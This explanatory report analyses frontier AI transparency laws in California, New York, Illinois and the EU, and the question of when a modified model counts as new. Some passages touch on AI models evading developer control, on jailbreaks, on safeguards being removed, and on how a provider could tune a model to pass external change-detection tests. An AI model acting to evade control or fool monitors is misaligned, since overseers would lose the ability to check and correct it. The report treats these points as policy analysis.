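# Enforcing transparency laws for frontier AI models that keep changing

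## What the laws require and who enforces them

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to disclose how they manage the most serious risks from those models. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each had one. The European rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026; New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Under broadly similar rules, a developer must write down its safety procedures, follow them, report on each new model and tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. None of the four laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

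New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, so California's statute is the one to understand first.

### Whom the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training.

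A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power, so the laws can apply before a model is finished. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes "large" in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the thresholds in the three states as materially identical. Businesses that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out for New York.

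The risk that a developer has to manage is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. Catastrophic risk, in all three states, means a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of these things:

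- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. Because the harm must come from one incident, a model that assisted thousands of unconnected small frauds would probably not qualify, however large the total loss.

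A framework is the set of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Several developers published such documents voluntarily before any law required them. The legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that not all of these developers reported consistently or sufficiently.

These definitions will become outdated. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Among other things, it must consider whether an outsider could verify that a company or model meets them. This matters because the public cannot directly measure how much computing power went into a training run. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new act to make them.

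### Why legislators chose disclosure

Under a licensing regime, a public agency would judge each model before release, much as drug regulators judge medicines. The agency would need agreed tests and a standard for passing them. Few such tests or standards exist for AI, and much of the relevant expertise is within AI companies.

California first tried a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024 and which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the resulting working group, sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It finds systemic opacity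 in key areas of the industry and recommends that policymakers require more disclosure, protect whistleblowers, encourage third-party evaluation and set up a system for reporting adverse events. It takes no position on any particular bill.

SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to carry this out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, the bill took "a very light-touch approach" and prescribed no particular standards for what developers disclose. To meet opposition, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. They had also removed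 a provision letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a year after SB 53 passed, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning behind the law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to produce evidence that could support better rules later.

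The argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone checking what companies write, and SB 53 is much more specific about what they must write than about how the state verifies it. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted robust mechanisms for independent verification and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, but the statute contains no safe harbour. It requires a large developer to describe its approach to third-party evaluation and to summarise how far outsiders took part, and a developer could apparently meet the second requirement by reporting that none did. SB 53 itself also gives no agency a right to inspect a company or test a model, so any such power would have to come from other law.

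The Carnegie report discloses that several of its contributors have changed jobs. Michael Chen, who did his part of the work at Oxford, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 study, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have moved to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and Marta Ziosi is at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Ziosi and colleagues note that Chen, Cuéllar and Ball had completed their work before these moves. People who helped write the main guide to implementing the law now work for the agency that administers it and for companies that it regulates, though this is not evidence that their advice was slanted.

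### California's duties

**The framework.** A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The words "comply with" matter most, because they turn a company's own statement of policy into something that the state can enforce. The California Legislature listed ten matters on which the developer must describe its approach:

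1. how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. the thresholds by which it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations it applies on the strength of those assessments;
4. how it reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
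6. how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures all this happens;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

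The statute sets no minimum in any of these areas, so two companies can set very different thresholds and both comply. A developer can also lower its risk of breaking its commitments by promising less.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

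Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

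The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report, no matter how capable it is.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Because the duty covers "any assessment", how much the office learns depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer has committed in its framework to assess internal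 use.

**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries. The office must review what developers send and may review what the public sends. From 1 January 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly report on the incidents.

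**Truthfulness and redaction.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not require them to routinely send that version to the state.

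**Whistleblowers.** Developers may not silence or punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are covered, though others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act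 Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) applies the channel requirement to all frontier developers, but the statute limits it to large ones.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, but only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. The office may share incident reports with other state agencies but is not required to.

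### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it cut the penalties and replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test.

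The remaining differences are mostly administrative, but they may matter more than the duties themselves. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Legislature's amending text lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, for instance on what developers disclose after an incident. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a comparable general power. Large developers fund the New York office in pro rata shares. They must also file a disclosure statement that names the company, its New York offices, its main owners and its contact persons, and renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model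 in the state. The filing is a form of registration rather than a license, since the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model looks dangerous.

New York's wording is also stricter in places. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, whereas a California framework must describe how it "approaches" them. In New York, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. They need the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

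Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, requires an annual disclosure statement, and charges fees to cover the cost of administration. Large developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so the official who can sue learns of incidents directly.

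Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date, with many of the substantive duties starting in 2028. The act sets a 2028 start date for the framework and audit duties but no separate date for the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents. On a plain reading, those duties begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. For the first year, a large developer would therefore have to provide summaries of assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice it will have one because California requires it.

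Law firms' comparisons are not always reliable on details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates, but California's SB 53 requires the same channel in nearly the same words. If anything, California's whistleblower rules are stronger, because they shift the burden of proof and provide for lawyers' fees, and the Illinois act itself does neither.

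### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers similar companies, but its criteria differ and do not include revenue. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, and a provider (the Act's word for developer) can argue that a model above it poses none. The Act also defines risk more broadly, including serious negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

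Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay and to keep the model secure. California, by contrast, mainly requires a company to describe what it does and then follow that description. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the details of the Article 55 duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories write a framework and, for each model, a Model Report with the risk assessment and the reasons for releasing the model. They send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the public may see only a summary. In California, the company publishes its framework, with any redactions, and the state receives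 no fuller copy.

The table sets out the four laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | What developers publish or file | By when | Who enforces | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (over $500 million revenue) | Public: framework, transparency report. To the Office of Emergency Services: internal-use summaries, incident reports | Framework: yearly review, material changes within 30 days. Transparency report: by deployment. Summaries: every 3 months or on the developer's own schedule. Incidents: 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
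| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but filings go to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also a disclosure statement | As in California, except incidents: 72 hours; other summary schedules need the office's consent; disclosure statement every 2 years | Attorney General; the office for disclosure statements and fees | 1 January 2027 |
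| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, but filings go to the emergency management agency and incident reports also to the Attorney General; also a disclosure statement and an audit report | Incidents: 72 hours. Disclosure statement: yearly. Framework and yearly audit: from 2028 | Attorney General; the agency for disclosure statements and fees | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
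| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed over 10^25 operations); no revenue test | To the AI Office: notification of the model, framework, Model Report, serious incident reports. Public: summaries where necessary | Notification: 2 weeks after meeting the threshold. Model Report: by market release. Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | European Commission, through the AI Office | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |

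California may soon go beyond requiring disclosure. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also reports a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals do not yet change any developer's duties. Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

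Enforcing the current laws depends largely on what triggers a duty, which is unclear because the American statutes define neither a "substantially modified" model nor a "material modification" of a framework. A breach may also be hard to prove when the developer writes the standard and holds most of the evidence. Enforcers also need the staff, skill and money to investigate.

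## When a changed model counts as a new one

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Companies keep adjusting and re-releasing their existing models, so the meaning of "substantially modified" largely determines how often outsiders get an updated account of the risks. The enacted text, as reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53* (2025), defines twelve terms, but not "new" or "substantially modified".

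SB 53 does not let any agency fill the gap by regulation. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to make rules only about incident reporting, where the office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard. An agency could publish informal guidance on the term, but the guidance would not bind a court, and it is unclear whether any agency has published any.

A court would probably look first at related law. SB 53's official summary mentions an older California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data and to do so again after a "substantial modification". AB 2013 defines that term to include any new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. If the court applied that definition to SB 53, most updates that users notice would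 require a new transparency report. A developer could reply that the drafters of SB 53 knew of the older definition and chose not to copy it.

The rest of SB 53 gives a court a little more guidance. The legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours a broad reading. Its statement of intent, which also appears in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ties the care it expects of developers to the scale of the foreseeable risks. On that view, a change is substantial if it affects catastrophic risk. But the transparency report must also list a model's languages, types of output and intended uses, and a model that gains speech output has changed its types of output without necessarily becoming more dangerous. No court has yet had to decide the question, but a workable reading might be that a modification is substantial when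 it makes the last transparency report wrong or misleading on something the statute requires it to cover.

### Leaving the test to the developer

The legislature did not provide a definition and asked large developers to write their own. Each framework must describe how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Large developers must also comply with their frameworks, so a clear test in a framework would bind the company that wrote it.

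Relying on a developer's own written test for what counts as a substantial change has two weaknesses. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports but not frameworks, so they may have no written test. A large developer can set a high threshold in its framework. The Attorney General could still argue that a change below that threshold was substantial in the ordinary sense of the word, because the duty to publish a transparency report does not depend on the framework. It is unclear how much weight a court would give the company's test.

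OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, shows that a framework may give little guidance on when a changed model counts as a new one. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. It contains no express test for a substantially modified model. It treats Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same kind of document, but its passage on when OpenAI will update a Model Report covers only models subject to the EU AI Act.

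OpenAI could point to a different passage, on "light touch evaluations", which are smaller tests the company may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has materially changed. The tests are partly meant to help it decide whether a Model Report needs updating. The passage arguably describes how OpenAI decides, but it gives little detail. OpenAI says only that it "may" run the tests and doesn't specify what result would settle the matter. If the Attorney General wanted to challenge OpenAI on this, arguing that the framework omits something SB 53 requires would probably be easier than proving that a particular update was substantial.

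At least one company subject to SB 53's wording seems content with it. Anthropic used the same language in its proposal for a federal law, under which developers should update system cards "if models are substantially modified". *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier version of the proposal, used "substantially revised".

### Added computing power

Training compute is the easiest thing to count, and SB 53 already adds it up across all of a model's training runs to decide whether the model is a frontier model.

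Suppose a company pretrains a model, meaning that it puts the model through the first long run on a large body of text and other data, using 7×10^25 operations. The model is below California's line of 10^26. The company then spends 4×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which it rewards the model for good answers and successful actions. The total is

7×10^25 + 4×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26,

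and the model is now a frontier model, although neither run would have made it one alone. It crossed the line three quarters of the way through the reinforcement learning, when the total reached 10^26. If the company had already released the earlier version, it needs a transparency report before or when it releases the later one. Strictly, the later version is a "new frontier model" and not a modified one, because the version it replaces was never a frontier model.

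Counting cumulative compute works less well for models already above the threshold. The total never falls, so every later version of a frontier model is also a frontier model, whether the developer adds 50% more training or an afternoon of fine-tuning. Using compute to test for substantial modification would require a second threshold, such as a percentage of the original training compute, but SB 53 doesn't set one.

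SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have treated a modified model as a new regulated model if its fine-tuning used enough compute. The version the California Assembly analysed left an agency to set the threshold. The version that reached the governor set an initial threshold of 3×10^25 operations, together with a minimum cost.

Any such number would catch large training runs and miss small ones that matter. A short run that removes a model's refusals of dangerous requests might add well under 1% to the total. The main threshold has the same weakness. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's models at the time would have fallen below 10^26 operations, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) than comparable models from OpenAI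 and Anthropic. More efficient training could also put more capable models under the threshold. The opposite error is also possible, since a large training run might make a model cheaper to run or better at Portuguese without changing its catastrophic risks.

Compute has the practical advantage that developers record it, so a regulator who obtained the training logs could check their calculations.

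### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models set a percentage threshold, though it applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

For a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the line is

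3×10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26.

A company that uses 1.1×10^26 operations to modify that model becomes a provider, but one that uses 0.9×10^26 does not. If the company does not know and cannot estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold for models in that class, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. This threshold is much lower, so a company that modifies a very large model has a reason to find out the original training compute.

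Few companies can afford modifications on the scale of the worked example, where the extra training alone would match California's threshold for a whole frontier model. The rule mainly reassures the many businesses that fine-tune models lightly. It could miss gradual change, because if several companies in turn each added 30%, none would become a provider unless the Commission added their modifications together.

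California's law is unclear about whether a company that modifies another developer's model must publish a transparency report. Suppose a company takes an openly available model trained with 9×10^25 operations and trains it further with 2×10^25. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run and the total exceeds 10^26. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and this company has used only about a fifth of it. Its lawyers would argue that it is not a frontier developer and owes no report. That is perhaps the more natural reading, but it would leave a frontier model on the market with no one obliged to report on it.

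The one-third rule does not apply to a provider's later work on its own model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider does to the model afterwards. The EU therefore has less need to decide when a provider's model has become a new one. The question is instead when the provider must revise its report on the existing model, which the Code of Practice covers separately.

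### Measured capability

An alternative test is what the changed model can do. If it can help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack that the old one could not, the public should presumably hear about it, even if the change took little training.

The frameworks already provide a basis for such a test, because developers sort models into levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI uses three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the second tier can, for example, automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. A rule that any move between tiers is a substantial modification would be simple to state. It would cover a small training run whose effects were large enough to move a model between tiers, but not large improvements within a tier.

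Measuring the change is harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. Ten runs are very few. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap this large would still turn up in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). To have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

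A rule based on differences between versions would often give no usable answer about whether a changed model counts as new. Fixed thresholds do somewhat better. If the threshold is finishing the range at all, both checkpoints meet it, and a report disclosing this about one would still be informative about the other. Under SB 53, however, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation is not deployment. If Anthropic had sent the second checkpoint only to AISI, no new report would have been due, even if the model had been twice as capable. If customers had also received it, it would be unclear whether a new report was due.

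Results also depend on the harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can all solve, but only by working out the rules as they play. The foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it as it works.

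ARC-AGI-3 does not measure catastrophic risk, but a 37-point gap from software alone shows that comparing models by score can mislead. An enforcer who compared last year's result under one harness with this year's under another could wrongly conclude that the model was new. The comparison has to hold the harness fixed, which is why the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. The higher figure is more relevant for judging how dangerous a model could be in use. OpenAI's framework similarly treats a one-time test of capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

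SB 53 leaves it unclear whether a better harness could itself be a substantial modification. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include software around the weights. But it defines a foundation model by its training, and elsewhere it refers to combining a model with "other software", which suggests that the software is separate. In ordinary usage, the harness is not part of the model. A developer that shipped a much more powerful harness with unchanged weights would have a good argument that it owed no new report, even though its customers would have a much more capable product.

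### Safeguards and access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance blog relying on Anthropic's account, describes how this worked for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public, and classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests) sent high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.

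If "model" means the trained weights, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single frontier model and one transparency report is enough. That seems acceptable if the report covers both versions. Anthropic wrote one system card for the earlier pair. SB 53 requires the developer to state any generally applicable restrictions on use, so a report that described only Fable's restrictions would be wrong about Mythos.

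Changes to a model's safeguards after release are harder to classify. For example, a developer might find that its classifiers are blocking too many legitimate customers and switch off half of the classifiers without retraining the model. Members of the public could then get help that was unavailable the day before, and the assessment in the last transparency report would assume safeguards that no longer exist. SB 1047 would have covered this directly, because its definition of "post-training modification" included removing safeguards and giving a model new tools, as well as fine-tuning. SB 53 has no such definition, so an enforcer would have to argue that a "version" of a model includes its safeguards, which is a reasonable reading given the law's purpose but strains its definitions.

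A safeguards test should also consider whether a change strengthens or weakens the safeguards. Developers constantly add filters and tighten refusals, sometimes within hours of discovering a new attack, and requiring a full report each time would discourage these improvements. The public needs to know when a developer weakens a safeguard. Some changes do both, for instance by loosening the rules for security researchers and tightening them for everyone else, so the developer would need to assess the overall effect.

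Widening access to a model raises the same difficulty, and SB 53's text gives even less basis for requiring a new report. A release to fifty vetted companies already counts as deployment. Opening the model to everyone a month later changes who can misuse it, but the model has not been modified and was already deployed, so on a plain reading the act requires nothing further. The original report had to describe the access restrictions accurately when the developer published it, but the act sets no express duty to correct it afterwards. A staged release, which is usually a sensible precaution, could therefore leave the public with a risk summary written for its first and smallest stage.

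### The developer's version name

A model's name is a poor test of whether the model is new, because the developer chooses the name. The test would at least be easy to enforce, since a company that calls a product 5.1 instead of 5 is publicly telling customers that it has changed. But the Anthropic examples show that the test can fail in both directions. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and the name Mythos Preview covered two checkpoints.

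Models also change without being renamed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) treats this as a problem of reference. A security claim is useful only if a later reader can tell which system it was about. In ordinary software, a version number or a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) usually identifies one fixed program. A hosted AI model is a bundle of weights, hidden instructions, classifiers, settings and serving software that the provider assembles when a request arrives, and the provider can change any part while keeping the same name.

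In April 2025, for example, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update and reversed it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. Researchers who had tested it the week before could not know whether their results still held.

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how common such changes are by studying a code that OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the configuration behind them. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, not even the dated snapshots, which customers choose because they want a model that stays the same.

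This is good evidence that a name does not identify a system. It is weaker evidence of substantial modification, because the code can change for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, such as new hardware. (Their summary of SB 53 is also loose. They write that the law requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to a system, but the justification requirement concerns changes to frameworks.)

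There are two proposed ways to detect that a model has changed. The provider could install a cryptographic mechanism that proves which configuration answered a request, or outsiders could regularly send the model test questions and look for shifts in its answers. The cryptographic mechanism needs the provider's cooperation. Outsiders could run their tests without it, but a provider that knew the questions could tune a changed model to answer them as before. Either method would help an enforcer establish that something had changed and when, but the enforcer would still have to show that the change mattered.

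The table applies the five tests to these cases.

| Case | Added compute | Measured capability | Safeguards | Use or access | Version name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | None between them | Same underlying model; users of Fable can get less from it | Different | Different | Different |
| Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unclear: 3 of 10 runs against 6 of 10 | No known difference | Depends on who received each | Same |
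| GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses | None | 62.7% against 99.9% | No known difference | Different software around the model | Same |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some; amount unknown | Behaviour changed; no known change in dangerous capability | No known difference | Same | Same |

No column separates the changes that matter for catastrophic risk from those that don't. The GPT-4o update was obvious to ordinary users but probably irrelevant to that risk. Turning Fable into Mythos would require no training but could affect the risk a great deal.

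### When the EU requires an updated Model Report

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives several examples of how this can happen rather than relying on a single test. The model's capabilities may have changed through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. Its uses, or the systems it is built into, may have changed. There may have been a serious incident or a near miss, or new evidence that the original tests were unreliable. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market.

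This approach handles the hard cases better than California's phrase does, because nobody has to decide whether the changed model is a "new model." A much stronger harness, weaker classifiers, or an expansion from fifty customers to the general public could each require an update, because each may undermine the reasons the provider gave for thinking the risk acceptable.

There is also a periodic check. In OpenAI's version, the company decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. A provider can rely on an earlier assessment of a comparable model for "similarly safe or safer" models if tests and known differences give no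 sign of greater risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has separate sections for such models and for Model Report updates.

The weakness is that the provider decides what is material and whether its grounds are reasonable, though it helps that the AI Office can question the reports. California does not automatically benefit from this. Any model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so a company selling it in both places must already do the European assessments. OpenAI's May 2026 framework could have promised Californians a new transparency report whenever one of those assessments led to an update, but it does not.

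### Release pace and legal deadlines

Frontier developers now release models at shorter intervals than most of the deadlines in these laws. 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on 22 September. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but internal safety tests led it to shelve the model, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

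A developer must publish a transparency report as soon as it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so frequent releases leave less time for testing. A developer that releases every three weeks has to finish its assessments in under three weeks, overlap them, or decide that some releases are not substantial modifications and need no report. The last option is more attractive the more vaguely "substantial modification" is defined.

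The other periods are long by comparison. A developer working at that speed could release four models in the three months between California's default summaries of internal-use risk, two in the 30 days it has to publish a changed framework, and eight in the six months between European checks. The exception for a more capable model due within a month might then apply almost continuously. This does less harm than it seems to, since each new model in the EU needs its own Model Report. The risk is that developers will neglect older models that customers still use.

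### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance when a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the device's software improves with each batch of data, the manufacturer could have to return to the FDA every time it retrains the software.

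In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan has three parts. First, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it explains how it will carry out and test each one, including what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, how well the result must perform and how it will tell users. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

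Suppose a company has software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that the updated software misses no more strokes than the old version on a fixed test set. The company could then update the software several times a year. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours as well, the plan would not cover this change, because the device would have a new purpose.

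The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not to general-purpose models. Changes that the provider planned and that its initial conformity assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification.

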